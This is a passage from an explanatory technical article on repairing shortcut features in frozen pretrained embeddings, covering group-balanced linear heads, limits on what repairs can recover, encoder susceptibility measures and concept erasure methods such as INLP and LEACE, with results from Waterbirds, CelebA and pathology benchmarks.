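# Removing shortcut features from frozen pretrained embeddings without retraining the encoder

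## Frozen embeddings, shortcuts and the repair task

An encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a product review or a photograph, into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Companies and research groups train encoders on very large collections of data, and other people then fit a small classifier on the embeddings for their own task. This takes little computation and is often accurate, but a well-known weakness is that the classifier may come to depend on something that goes along with the right answer in its training data but not elsewhere. Post-hoc repair methods try to correct this by altering the embeddings or the classifier while leaving the encoder unchanged.

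*Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li et al., 2026) describes a current encoder from Google. The model splits text, images, audio or video into tokens, and a transformer, the standard architecture of language models, computes a vector for each token. The model then averages these vectors and applies a linear projection to get a single vector of 3,072 numbers. Google trained it on pairs that belong together, such as a query and its matching passage, so that paired items get similar vectors and unrelated items get dissimilar ones. Similarity is measured as cosine similarity, x·y / (‖x‖‖y‖), which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

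Related inputs therefore lie near each other, and inputs can be related in many ways. In OpenAI's developer guide *Vector embeddings*, a clustering algorithm splits the embeddings of 1,000 Amazon food reviews into four groups. One group is about dog food, one consists of negative reviews, and two consist of positive reviews. So the embeddings reflect both topic and sentiment, and a classifier trained on them can use either.

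That classifier is called the head, and it is usually linear. For an embedding x, it computes a score w·x + b and predicts one label if the score is above zero and the other if it is below. Training sets only the weights w and the offset b. The encoder is frozen, so its own weights never change. A head trained on unmodified embeddings is a plain head, and it is the baseline for every repair. Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, found that several published repairs score below this baseline on a benchmark of vehicle images.

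### Why people leave the encoder fixed

The obvious reason to freeze an encoder is to save computation. The image encoder in Mertia and colleagues' main experiments, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, has about 300 million parameters, while the linear map they train on its embeddings has about 0.59 million. Retraining the encoder would mean running the whole model forwards and backwards over the training data many times. A frozen encoder runs forwards once per example, and the stored embeddings can then be used to train any number of heads, so the saving grows with the number of tasks. OpenAI's *text-embedding-3-large* costs $0.13 per million tokens, so embedding a thousand reviews of a hundred tokens each costs about a cent. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) presents a Meta image encoder, whose largest version has 7 billion parameters, designed so that a single forward pass through the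 frozen model can serve many tasks.

Often users can't retrain the encoder anyway, because they don't have its weights. A customer of OpenAI's embedding service sends text and gets back a vector, but has no access to the model's weights. Google's AlphaEarth condenses a year of satellite observations of each 10-metre square of ground into 64 numbers. Google released these numbers but not the model, as *OlmoEarth* (2025) notes. *Inferring Height from Earth Embeddings* (2026) lists more than half a dozen other projects that publish embeddings of the Earth's surface as ready-made datasets.

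Users can get good results from the embeddings alone. Mughees, Montefoschi and colleagues (2026), in *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps*, mapped cultivated land in Maine with light classifiers on AlphaEarth embeddings and reached about 93.7% accuracy on held-out patches. Logistic regression, a linear head, came within 0.3 percentage points of a much more elaborate ensemble. Fine-tuning made little difference in Maine. At 385 points that two people had labelled by eye, a map built on frozen embeddings matched their labels 95.3% of the time and a fine-tuned model 93.5%, a gap that chance could explain. *OlmoEarth*, which presents a rival model that users can fine-tune, treats the lack of that option in AlphaEarth as a real drawback. The Maine result covers only one block of land in one state, and I would not expect frozen embeddings to do as well on every task.

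Retraining the encoder also causes problems when several programs share its embeddings. Lee, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Gemini Embedding*, point out that users can compute embeddings in advance and apply the same ones to classification, clustering, ranking and retrieval. A company that does so has one large index that many programs read. If someone fine-tunes the encoder to improve one classifier, the new vectors no longer match the old ones, and the company must recompute the whole index. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Bill Falls*, tested ways for companies that switch encoders to avoid that work, but the methods only postponed it. Any company that wants to retire its old index must eventually encode every document again, which takes days of accelerator time for hundreds of millions of documents. The programs may also need different features. Topic can mislead a program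 that judges sentiment, but a program that routes reviews to the right department needs it. A repair applied after the vectors are read from the store, and only for one task, leaves them intact for the other programs.

### A shortcut in 1,000 reviews

Suppose a shop trains a head on 1,000 reviews to tell positive ones from negative ones. Its customers happen to like the food and dislike the furniture.

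| Group | Training reviews | Type | Accuracy of a topic-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food, positive | 450 | aligned | 100% |
| Food, negative | 50 | conflicting | 0% |
| Furniture, positive | 50 | conflicting | 0% |
| Furniture, negative | 450 | aligned | 100% |

A rule that labels every food text "positive" and every furniture text "negative" gets 900 of the 1,000 right without considering anyone's opinion. Topic is a shortcut feature because it predicts the label in the training data but not where the shop will use the classifier. The opinion in the text is the core feature, which predicts the label in both places. Examples that follow the training link between topic and label are called aligned, and those that break it are called conflicting.

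The food reviews share a topic, so their embeddings lie close together, and among them positive labels outnumber negative ones nine to one. A group of nearby embeddings in which one label heavily outnumbers the others is a label-skewed cluster. The food-and-furniture example comes from *SCISSOR* (Yang, Prenkaj and Kasneci, 2025), which adds that a complaint about ice cream will probably land among the food reviews, and so look positive, even if no training review mentioned ice cream. The counts above are invented, but *CURE* (Kocak, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites a real case, in which a sentiment classifier built on the language model LLaMA 2 tied food to the positive label on Yelp reviews.

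On a balanced test set, with 250 reviews in each group, the topic-only rule scores 50%, which is chance. On a site where the proportions are reversed, so that most furniture reviews are positive and most food reviews are negative, it scores 10%. Each score equals the share of aligned examples in the test data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on data in which the link between shortcut and label differs from training. For a head that relies on a shortcut, it depends heavily on which such data the tester picks.

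Worst-group accuracy is steadier. It is the lowest accuracy among the groups formed by every combination of label and shortcut value. For the topic-only rule, it is 0% on all three datasets. Overall accuracy can hide such a failure because the groups where the shortcut conflicts with the label tend to be small. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, consists of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) gives the sizes of its four training groups as 3,498, 184, 56 and 1,057, so the two small groups make up 5% of the training images.

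Training can settle on topic, even though the text states the opinion, if the embedding carries sentiment imperfectly. Suppose its sentiment cue is right for 80% of the reviews in every group. Among the 500 food reviews, 130 then have a negative cue. Of these, 90 are positive reviews with a misleading cue (a fifth of 450) and 40 are negative reviews with a correct one (four fifths of 50), so "positive" is still the better guess for all 130. Likewise, "negative" is the better guess for furniture reviews with a positive cue. The most accurate rule on the training data therefore uses topic alone, which is right for 90% of reviews, compared with 80% for the cue. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey of the field, says one reason models take shortcuts is that the relevant features can be noisier than the spurious ones.

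A head that used only the sentiment cue would score 80% on the training mix, on the balanced set and in the worst group. So a successful repair can look like a ten-point loss to someone who tests only on data like the training set.

### What the embedding represents and what the head uses

The survey distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from a shortcut, which appears when a model bases its decisions on that correlation. Its definition builds on an earlier overview, *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). A frozen encoder requires a further distinction, because an embedding can represent the topic without the head using it.

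Let u be a vector of length 1 that points from furniture reviews towards food reviews in the embedding space. Moving an embedding a distance t along u changes the head's score by t(w·u). If w·u is zero, the move doesn't change the score, even though the embedding still contains the topic. If w·u is large, the head has learned to use the topic. In the review example, the encoder learned to represent food, which is useful, and the head learned the false association between food and positive reviews from 1,000 reviews. Mertia and colleagues stress that pretraining data also has spurious correlations, so the encoder can learn false associations too.

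Kirichenko and colleagues trained an image classifier on Waterbirds data in which the background matched the bird type 95% of the time. Its accuracy on the worst group was 73.8%. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the same classifier reached 93.7%. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight. However, their encoder had been trained on the biased images. A frozen encoder hasn't been trained on the task, so one has to test whether its embeddings contain the core feature.

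### Three places to act

The first option is to edit the embedding itself with a fixed projection. The simplest version replaces x with x − (u·x)u, where u is a unit vector along the shortcut direction. This subtracts the component of x in that direction. If an embedding had only two coordinates, topic and sentiment, and topic were the shortcut, then (0.6, 0.8) would become (0, 0.8). A single projection, computed once from labelled examples or a description of the shortcut, applies to every embedding. LEACE, a formula for erasing a labelled concept, belongs to this family.

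A small trained map or module goes between the encoder and the head. Mertia and colleagues train a single square matrix, which starts as the identity, so it changes nothing at first. Kocak and colleagues add small neural networks instead.

One can also leave the embeddings unchanged and train the head differently. Kirichenko and colleagues retrain the last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. The shop could do the same by keeping 50 reviews from each group and discarding the other 800, or it could keep all 1,000 and count each conflicting review nine times. Either way, topic no longer predicts the label, and the 80% cue becomes the best predictor.

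Applying a projection or other linear map to the embedding gives a linear head no new decision boundaries, but it changes which boundary training finds. If a matrix W is followed by a head with weights v, the score is v·(Wx) = (Wᵀv)·x, which is the score of a linear head with weights Wᵀv on the original embedding. A nonlinear module can create new boundaries, but it adds parameters that must be fit on the same biased data.

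### "Debiasing" and its history

Much of this work is called debiasing. For frozen embeddings, the word means reducing a classifier's reliance on a shortcut, which may or may not be a demographic attribute. Mertia and colleagues apply the same method to an age classifier with a demographic shortcut and to a bird classifier that relies on backgrounds. The reasons for the repair differ between such cases, but the technical differences are small, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* observes.

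The first repairs targeted demographic attributes. In 2016 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues found a gender direction in word vectors, which are embeddings of single words, and projected it out of words that should be neutral, such as job titles. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed in 2019 that the repaired words still clustered by gender, so much of the gender information had survived. In 2020 Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues projected repeatedly, each time training a new linear classifier for the attribute and removing the direction it used, while Paul Pu Liang and colleagues applied projection to sentence embeddings. Repairs of image embeddings followed, many of them for CLIP. Mertia and colleagues describe two from 2024: FairerCLIP, which needs a person to name the unwanted attribute, and RoboShot, which uses a language model to propose the attribute and then projects it out. PRISM, from 2025,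 also starts from a language model's proposals but learns its projection. Mertia and colleagues' own method, from October 2026, uses only class labels and the distances between embeddings, so it needs no description of the shortcut.

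## Testing whether the frozen embedding holds the signal the task needs

None of these repairs can work if the frozen embedding lacks the core feature. A user can check for that feature with little compute by training a linear head on a small dataset in which the shortcut doesn't predict the label, then measuring its accuracy on the worst group. The user can interpret the result by deriving mathematically the best that any repair could achieve.

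### No repair adds information about the label

Write Y for the label, X for the embedding and g for the repair, which may be a projection, a matrix or a neural network. When a new review arrives, g receives only X. The data-processing inequality then gives

I(Y; g(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If half the reviews are positive, I(Y; X) is one bit when the embedding completely determines the label and zero when the two are unrelated. A repair can preserve or lose this information, but it can't create any.

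The same holds for accuracy. If h classifies repaired embeddings, then h(g(x)) classifies the original embeddings with the same answers, and so with the same accuracy in every group. In the shop example, suppose the only information about opinion in the embedding is the sentiment cue, which is right for 80% of the reviews in each group. Then no repair can raise worst-group accuracy above 80%. Extra training data or a description of the shortcut may help someone choose a better g, but g still receives only the embedding of each new review.

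But a repair can make information easier to use. Suppose an embedding has two coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the label is positive exactly when they match. The embedding determines the label, but a linear head can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly. If a small nonlinear module first multiplies the two coordinates, a linear head can classify all four correctly.

A representation can hold a lot of information about the label and still produce a poor classifier. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) tracked networks trained on coloured handwritten digits, with colour as the shortcut. Even when a network's internal representation held a lot of information about the digit, worst-group accuracy dropped substantially if the representation also held a lot about colour, especially if it held more about colour than about the digit.

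### A linear map gives a linear head no new boundaries

Every linear head on a mapped embedding Wx is also a linear head on x. If W is invertible, a head w on x gives the same outputs as a head with weights (Wᵀ)⁻¹w on Wx, so both embeddings allow the same set of linear classifiers. If W is not invertible, as with a projection, Wx allows only some of these classifiers.

When an invertible linear repair improves a linear head, the original embedding already allowed that better head, and the repair only helped training find it. This can happen through regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Suppose a repair shrinks the topic coordinate to a tenth of its size. The head now needs a topic weight ten times as large to have the same effect on the score, which makes a penalty on squared weights a hundred times as large for that coordinate. Training will tend to rely on sentiment instead. Without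 a penalty, the best-fitting head multiplies its topic weight by ten and its predictions stay the same.

Regularisation can make a large difference to worst-group accuracy, even with the same embeddings. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted heads to about 500 balanced Waterbirds images, each with an embedding of 2,048 numbers. Worst-group accuracy was 87.7% without a penalty and 92.9% with an ℓ1 penalty (on the sum of the absolute weights). *Freeze then Train* (2022) shows that retraining the last layer works less well when the core feature makes up only a small part of the embedding, because the head has to amplify it.

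Normalisation can also make the combined system nonlinear. Many pipelines rescale each vector to length 1 after mapping it. The head's score is then v·Wx/‖Wx‖ + b, which is positive exactly when v·Wx + b‖Wx‖ is positive. The boundary is the same as without rescaling if b is zero, and curved otherwise.

When an embedding has more coordinates than there are training examples, many heads can fit the training data perfectly, and the training procedure, including the optimiser, determines which one is found. Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) used L-BFGS in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, but they point out that stochastic gradient descent, especially if stopped early, can find very different heads, including some with better worst-group accuracy.

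Their main experiment shows how far a linear repair can go while staying within the same set of classifiers. They used a ResNet-50, an image network pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection, without training it on Waterbirds. They then trained one linear map to split each embedding into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background and a remainder, and a second to reconstruct the original embedding from the three parts. To train these maps, they repeated images from the rare groups until all four groups were the same size.

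| Input to the linear head | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Whole embedding (plain head) | 60.2% |
| 20 main directions of variation in the embedding | 51.3% |
| 100 coordinates that respond most to the bird rather than the background | 67.7% |
| Bird part of the split embedding | 78.7% |
| 20 main directions of variation in the bird part | 81.7% |

Every classifier in the table is a linear head on the original embedding, so the gain of 21.5 points over the plain head came entirely from changing the training to find a better head. That training required a group label for every training image. The second row shows that generic clean-up can hurt. Keeping only the directions along which the embeddings vary most made the plain head worse, because those directions usually contain the background.

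### When no training example breaks the link

When two features always occur together in the training data, no algorithm can determine from the training pairs alone which one is the shortcut. Suppose every food review is positive and every furniture review is negative. One shop wants to detect opinions, and another wants to sort food from furniture. If both train with the same algorithm on the same embeddings and labels, they get the same head. But a complaint about food should get the negative label for the first shop and the food label, which is the positive one, for the second, so the head will be wrong for one of them.

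In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) drew handwritten digits with ten textures and varied how often the texture matched the digit in the training data. They then fitted a linear head to each of ten fixed image representations and tested it on images where texture and digit matched and on images where they conflicted. Seven representations came from pretrained encoders, including DINOv2 and a version of CLIP. The other three were raw pixels and two networks with random weights, so the averages below don't describe pretrained encoders alone.

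| Training images with matching texture | Accuracy, matched images | Accuracy, conflicting images | Conflicting images on which the head chose the texture's class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 0.617 | 0.589 | 0.051 |
| 25% | 0.766 | 0.568 | 0.090 |
| 50% | 0.861 | 0.505 | 0.174 |
| 75% | 0.912 | 0.383 | 0.313 |
| 100% | 0.987 | 0.005 | 0.975 |

When texture perfectly predicted the label in training, the heads were nearly perfect on matched images and got almost every conflicting image wrong. The embeddings still held a usable digit signal, since heads trained on the same representations with uninformative texture got 59% of conflicting images right (first row). Neither adjusting the regularisation nor compressing the embeddings solved the problem. With 128 principal components, heads trained with perfectly predictive texture still got only 0.5% of conflicting images right. The audit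 did not test texture-label agreement between 75% and 100%, the range that includes benchmarks such as Waterbirds.

Park and colleagues repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10 photographs, blending a texture into each one. Accuracy on images where texture and object conflicted averaged 0.114 with a perfectly predictive texture and 0.282 with a much fainter one. When the two features are perfectly correlated in training, the data don't determine how the head weights them, and the fainter texture left more weight for the object.

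A simple model shows why. Let an embedding be y·c + a·s plus Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. The label y and the shortcut a are each +1 or −1, c is the direction of the core feature and s that of the shortcut. If a always equals y in training, the standard linear head has weights Σ⁻¹(c + s). On conflicting examples, where a = −y, its average score in favour of the correct label is

(c + s)ᵀΣ⁻¹(c − s) = cᵀΣ⁻¹c − sᵀΣ⁻¹s.

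The head therefore gets most conflicting examples right only if the core feature separates the classes more widely, relative to the noise, than the shortcut does. Whether it does depends on the encoder, not the labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) proves a related result for this extreme case. The groups present in training all have the same error rate, below 50%, and the groups missing from training typically have a higher one.

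Ordinary validation does not reveal the problem. In one CIFAR-10 comparison, Park and colleagues trained two heads on the same vision transformer. The first was trained on data in which half the textures matched, and the second on degraded images in which all of them did. The heads scored 0.894 and 0.891 respectively on matched images, but 0.725 and 0.037 on conflicting images.

The missing information has to come from outside the training pairs. A few conflicting examples would provide it, and a description of the shortcut might too. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) presents BEE, a method for encoders that place images and words in the same space. BEE trains a linear head, then searches for concepts whose text embeddings resemble the head's weights but are unrelated to the class. It can name shortcuts without counterexamples, but it needs outside knowledge to first filter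 out the concepts that do belong to a class.

### The group-balanced head

If conflicting examples exist, the practical test is to fit a linear head on data with equal numbers from each group. Since a linear map followed by a linear head is itself a linear head, the worst-group accuracy of this balanced head estimates what any linear repair could reach. The procedure, following Kirichenko and colleagues, is:

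1. Label a few hundred examples with both the class and the shortcut value, and set some aside for testing.
2. From the rest, keep the whole of the smallest group and draw equally many examples at random from each of the others.
3. Standardise the embeddings and fit a logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty, choosing the strength of the penalty by worst-group accuracy on validation data.
4. Repeat with new random draws, average the weights and measure worst-group accuracy on the test examples.

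The averaging in the last step is worth the small effort. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs where the label is hair colour and the shortcut is gender, one fit gave 85% and the average of three gave 88.6%.

The result is an estimate and can be too high or too low. If the smallest test group has 50 examples and the head gets 80% of them right, the standard error is nearly six points. The head may also fall short of the best linear classifier because there is too little data or the penalty is wrong. Darbinyan and colleagues trained heads without a penalty on Waterbirds images, balancing only the land and water backgrounds, and called the resulting 82.9% an upper bound for their setting. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.7% with a frozen ResNet-50 that was also pretrained on ImageNet. They balanced all four groups, used the ℓ1 penalty and averaged ten fits, so the 82.9% limit was partly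 due to how Darbinyan and colleagues fitted the head.

A low score can also mean that the signal is present but the linear head can't read it. Fitting a small nonlinear classifier on the same balanced data helps to check this. If it does clearly better on test data, the embedding holds information that the linear head can't use. If it does no better, the signal may be absent, or a few hundred examples may be too few to train the nonlinear classifier.

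The balanced head is also the simplest repair, so if it performs well enough, it can be used as is. Other methods are useful when group labels are scarce or several heads need to share one repaired embedding, and they are needed when the aim is to hide an attribute. As *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) points out, retraining only the final layer changes how much each feature contributes to the prediction but leaves the shortcut just as easy to decode from the embedding.

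### Deep feature reweighting and purely pretrained encoders

The recipe comes from deep feature reweighting, which Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2022. They trained the whole network in the ordinary way on the biased data, then replaced its last layer with one fitted on a small balanced set. At the time, many researchers thought that a network needed special training to avoid relying on shortcuts. The leading method, Group DRO, gave extra weight to the worst-served groups throughout training and needed a group label for every training example. Deep feature reweighting reached a worst-group accuracy of 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for Group DRO.

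The network in these results had already adapted its features to birds or hair, so it was not a frozen encoder. In a more relevant control experiment, in the paper's appendix, Kirichenko and colleagues took the ImageNet network without any training on the task and fitted only the balanced head. In another control, they fine-tuned all of the same ImageNet network on the balanced data.

| Encoder and training | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
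|---|---|---|
| Whole network trained on biased data, original head | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Whole network trained on biased data, then balanced head | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ImageNet network kept frozen, balanced head | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet network fine-tuned on balanced data only | 89.3% | 84.4% |

On Waterbirds, unfreezing the network and training it on the balanced images added only 0.6 points, less than the variation between runs. ImageNet includes many bird species, so it's not surprising that the frozen embedding separates waterbirds from landbirds well. On CelebA, unfreezing added 11 points. The balanced data were evidently enough to learn hair colour, but the frozen embedding did not encode it in a form that a linear head could use. A linear repair of that embedding is unlikely to close the gap.

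The choice of encoder therefore limits how well the repair can work. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), a follow-up by the same group, found that the pretraining strategy strongly affected how well a balanced head could decode the core feature, while strong regularisation during training made little difference on most benchmarks. Similarly, Park and colleagues found that when texture was uninformative, the frozen representations from which a linear head could most easily read shape gave the best accuracy on conflicting images.

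Fitting the balanced head on held-out data, as Kirichenko and colleagues recommended, probably matters less for frozen encoders. They got better results with held-out data than with training data, by 2.7 points on Waterbirds and 7.6 on CelebA, but their network had already been fitted to the training data. An encoder trained on neither set treats them alike, so users can take their balanced examples from either.

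### Versions without group labels

Group labels are expensive, so two later methods try to use the classifier's mistakes instead. One of these, automatic feature reweighting (Qiu et al., 2023), holds out a random part of the training data and retrains the last layer on it, giving more weight to examples on which the first model had a high loss. These examples often conflict with the shortcut.

*ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) compares examples from different classes that the model assigns to the same class. Whatever they have in common is a candidate shortcut. It learns a small set of directions such that projecting the embeddings onto them is enough to reproduce the shared prediction. It then retrains the head to classify the full embeddings correctly but be unable to predict the class from the projections alone.

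On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 45.6% for the original model to 77.8% with automatic feature reweighting and 83.4% with ShortcutProbe. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another and negation words are the shortcut, the original model scored 67.0%, automatic feature reweighting 66.6% and ShortcutProbe 74.3%. ShortcutProbe beat deep feature reweighting on all five datasets for which Zheng and colleagues report worst-group accuracy, but they gave deep feature reweighting only class labels, so it could not balance the groups. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached 88.3% on CelebA with group labels. Zheng and colleagues trained their encoders on the biased task first, so how well ShortcutProbe works on purely pretrained embeddings is still an open question.

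Both methods need examples that the model misclassifies. When Zheng and colleagues used the Waterbirds training set to find shortcuts, ShortcutProbe barely helped, because the model already classified most of those images correctly. It performed considerably better with held-out images. If the shortcut matches the label in every available example, relying on it causes no mistakes, and neither method can detect it.

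### Estimating susceptibility from distances

The balanced head estimates how well a repaired classifier could do. Before choosing an encoder, it can also help to know how badly a plain head will do if the training data turn out to be skewed. *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models* (Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens, 2026) proposes a measure called CRoMa that needs only the embeddings and two sets of labels.

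They studied encoders for microscope images of tissue. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so if one hospital supplies most of the tumour images, a head can learn to recognise the hospital. For each image, CRoMa finds the five nearest images with the same biology from a different hospital, and the five nearest with different biology from the same hospital. Call the average distances d_bio and d_hosp. The margin is

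(d_hosp − d_bio) / (d_hosp + d_bio).

The margin lies between −1 and 1. If the biological matches are at distance 0.2 and the hospital matches at 0.3, the margin is 0.2. A negative margin means that images from the same hospital lie closer together than images of the same biology. This is a bad sign because a head whose score varies smoothly has to give near neighbours similar scores, an idea that *SCISSOR* formalises as a lemma.

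Grisi and colleagues computed the median margin for 20 pathology encoders. On Camelyon, a set of 20,400 lymph-node images from two hospitals, a nearest-neighbour classifier told tumour from normal tissue with 93% to 99% accuracy, depending on the encoder, and identified the hospital with 91% to 100% accuracy. Every encoder therefore captured both signals, but the median margins ranged from −0.44 to 0.20. CONCH and Hibou-L both recognised tumours with 97% accuracy, yet their medians were at opposite ends of this range.

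The researchers then trained linear heads on data in which they gradually strengthened the link between hospital and diagnosis, and measured how much of its above-chance accuracy each head lost. Heads trained on encoders with higher margins lost less. The table gives the rank correlation between the margin and the retained accuracy, where 1 would mean the two rankings agree perfectly.

| Benchmark | Hospitals seen in training | Held-out hospitals |
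|---|---|---|
| Camelyon (lymph nodes) | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| TCGA-4x4 (four cancer types) | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Tolkach-ESCA (oesophagus) | 0.93 | 0.77 |

The correlations fall on held-out hospitals because accuracy there also depends on how well the head generalizes to unfamiliar staining and scanners, whether or not it uses the shortcut. With only 20 encoders, the lowest correlation, 0.64, is compatible with a true value from about 0.3 to 0.8.

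A much simpler measurement, how accurately a nearest-neighbour classifier identifies the hospital, ranks the encoders almost as CRoMa does. On Camelyon, its rank correlation with the median margin is −0.94. CRoMa's advantage is that it gives a value for each image. Virchow2, one of the two encoders with the highest median margin, still had zero or negative margins for 12.9% of the images, and a hospital could check whether these come from one type of patient. CRoMa needs the same two labels as the balanced head, so it doesn't save any labelling, and it can't reveal a shortcut that nobody has labelled. Grisi and colleagues tested it only with hospitals as the shortcut.

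### How much a repair at the output can undo

All the repairs considered here act on the encoder's output, but a shortcut may arise deep inside a network. In *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) measured where shortcuts arise in four image networks. They divided each network into six blocks and trained two copies in parallel, one on skewed data and one on clean data, with some blocks shared between them. By changing which blocks learned from which data, they could attribute the extra errors to different parts of the network.

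No single block explained the shortcut. The early and middle blocks mostly encoded the spurious feature, while the later ones mostly stopped using the core feature, which the paper calls forgetting. The blocks also interacted. In a ResNet-18 trained on photographs with a misleading watermark, the individual blocks' contributions to encoding added up to about 144% of the total effect, while their contributions to forgetting added up to only about 11%. Correcting one internal layer is therefore unlikely to remove a shortcut.

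The result is fairly encouraging for repairs at the output. When nearly all the training images were skewed, training only the last layer on clean data removed 67% to 88% of the extra errors. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-18 had an error rate of 2.1% after clean training and 18.2% after skewed training. Training only its last layer on clean data would remove 67% of that increase, leaving an error rate of about 7.4%. The rest of the damage was in earlier blocks, which a new linear head cannot repair.

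These networks had learned from the skewed data, so the percentages don't carry over directly to a frozen encoder. The user's skewed data has no effect on an encoder pretrained elsewhere, but the encoder may have discarded the core feature because of its own pretraining. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that networks sometimes drop key attributes towards the last layer. They trained a balanced head on features selected from all layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. This method leaves the encoder's weights unchanged but requires access to its earlier layers. A customer who receives only the final vector from an embedding service can't use it and may have to switch to another encoder.

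### Interpreting the test

The important results are the gap between the plain head's and the balanced head's scores on the same test data, and whether the balanced head is accurate enough for the task. No universal threshold defines a good score.

| Outcome | What it implies | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Plain and balanced heads both do well on the worst group | The plain head hardly relies on the shortcut | Keep the plain head |
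| Plain head does badly, balanced head does well | The core feature is present and a linear head can use it | Use the balanced head, or another repair if several heads must share the embedding |
| Balanced linear head does badly, balanced nonlinear classifier does clearly better | The core feature is present, but not in linear form | Try a small nonlinear module |
| Both balanced classifiers do badly, even with more data | The embedding probably lacks the core feature | Try features from earlier layers, fine-tuning or another encoder |
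| Balanced head does well at familiar sites and badly at new ones | Something besides the known shortcut differs between sites | Collect examples from more sites |
| The smallest test group has only a few dozen examples | The score is too uncertain to act on | Label more examples from that group |
| No example breaks the link between shortcut and label | The labels can't identify the shortcut, and nobody can build a balanced set | Collect conflicting examples or use a description of the shortcut |

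## Projecting out a shortcut that has been labelled

Many datasets already label the shortcut, such as the department a shop review came from or the source and language of an archived document. If every training example has such a label, a user can fit a projection that stops linear models from predicting the shortcut from the embeddings. Researchers call this concept erasure.

Like any projection, an eraser leaves a linear head with fewer possible boundaries. In the shop example, let d be the mean embedding of the food reviews minus the mean embedding of the furniture reviews. A successful eraser multiplies embeddings by a matrix A for which Ad = 0, so any linear head on the erased embeddings must give food and furniture reviews the same average score. This normally excludes the topic-only rule. The main weakness of the approach is that it can also exclude a good sentiment head if the food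 reviews in the training data really are more positive.

### From labels to a repaired head

1. Give every training example a shortcut label, using a few categories with many examples each.
2. Run the encoder once, store the embeddings and set aside test examples from every combination of task label and shortcut value.
3. Fit the eraser to the training embeddings and their shortcut labels. Most erasers ignore the task label, so the shop can include reviews that nobody has marked as positive or negative.
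4. Train a new linear probe (a classifier used only for testing) to predict the shortcut from the erased embeddings. On held-out examples, its loss should be no lower than that of a constant guess.
5. Apply the same eraser to every embedding, including those of new inputs.
6. Train the head on the erased embeddings and compare its worst-group accuracy with that of the plain head and the group-balanced head.

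If the pipeline rescales vectors to length 1, it should do so before step 3. Rescaling after erasure divides each vector by a different number, which can make the group means differ again.

### Iterative nullspace projection

*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which first trains a linear probe with weights w to predict the shortcut. INLP then removes each embedding's component along w. This projects the embeddings onto the null space of w (the vectors x for which w·x = 0), so the probe gives every example the same score. A new probe can usually still predict the shortcut from other directions, so INLP repeats both steps until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common shortcut label. If the shortcut has two values, each round removes one dimension.

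Ravfogel and colleagues first tried INLP on GloVe word vectors, with gender as the concept to erase. A linear classifier separated male-associated from female-associated words perfectly at the start, but was only 49.3% accurate after 35 rounds. Learned directions worked much better than hand-picked ones. Ten rounds of INLP reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to 54.4%, whereas removing ten directions defined by word pairs such as "she" and "he" only reduced it to 80.7%. A small neural network could still recover gender with 85.0% accuracy after all 35 rounds, so INLP doesn't hide a shortcut from a nonlinear module that comes after it.

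"Null It Out" also classified about 393,000 online biographies into 28 professions, using embeddings from a frozen BERT, a 2018 language model. For each profession, it measured the gap between the shares of women and men that the head classified correctly, then took the root mean square of these gaps. INLP reduced this combined gap from 0.184 to 0.095, but accuracy fell from 80.9% to 75.2%. Each probe was fitted to biographies from one randomly chosen profession, because gender can be predictable within a profession, such as nursing, even when it is unpredictable across the whole dataset. The procedure used 300 probes on embeddings with only 768 dimensions.

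### Linear guardedness

A single projection can be enough to remove a shortcut. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, removed only the direction d between the two group means. Linear classifiers then predicted gender from the word vectors about as poorly as they did after 35 rounds of INLP, and the words' nearest neighbours changed less than with INLP.

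Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why this works. Linear guardedness is the state in which no linear predictor of a concept beats a constant guess. They measure this by expected loss, for any convex loss such as squared error or cross-entropy, and show that the following conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of the shortcut has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess.
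- Every shortcut group has the same mean embedding.
- Every coordinate of the embedding has zero covariance with every shortcut label.

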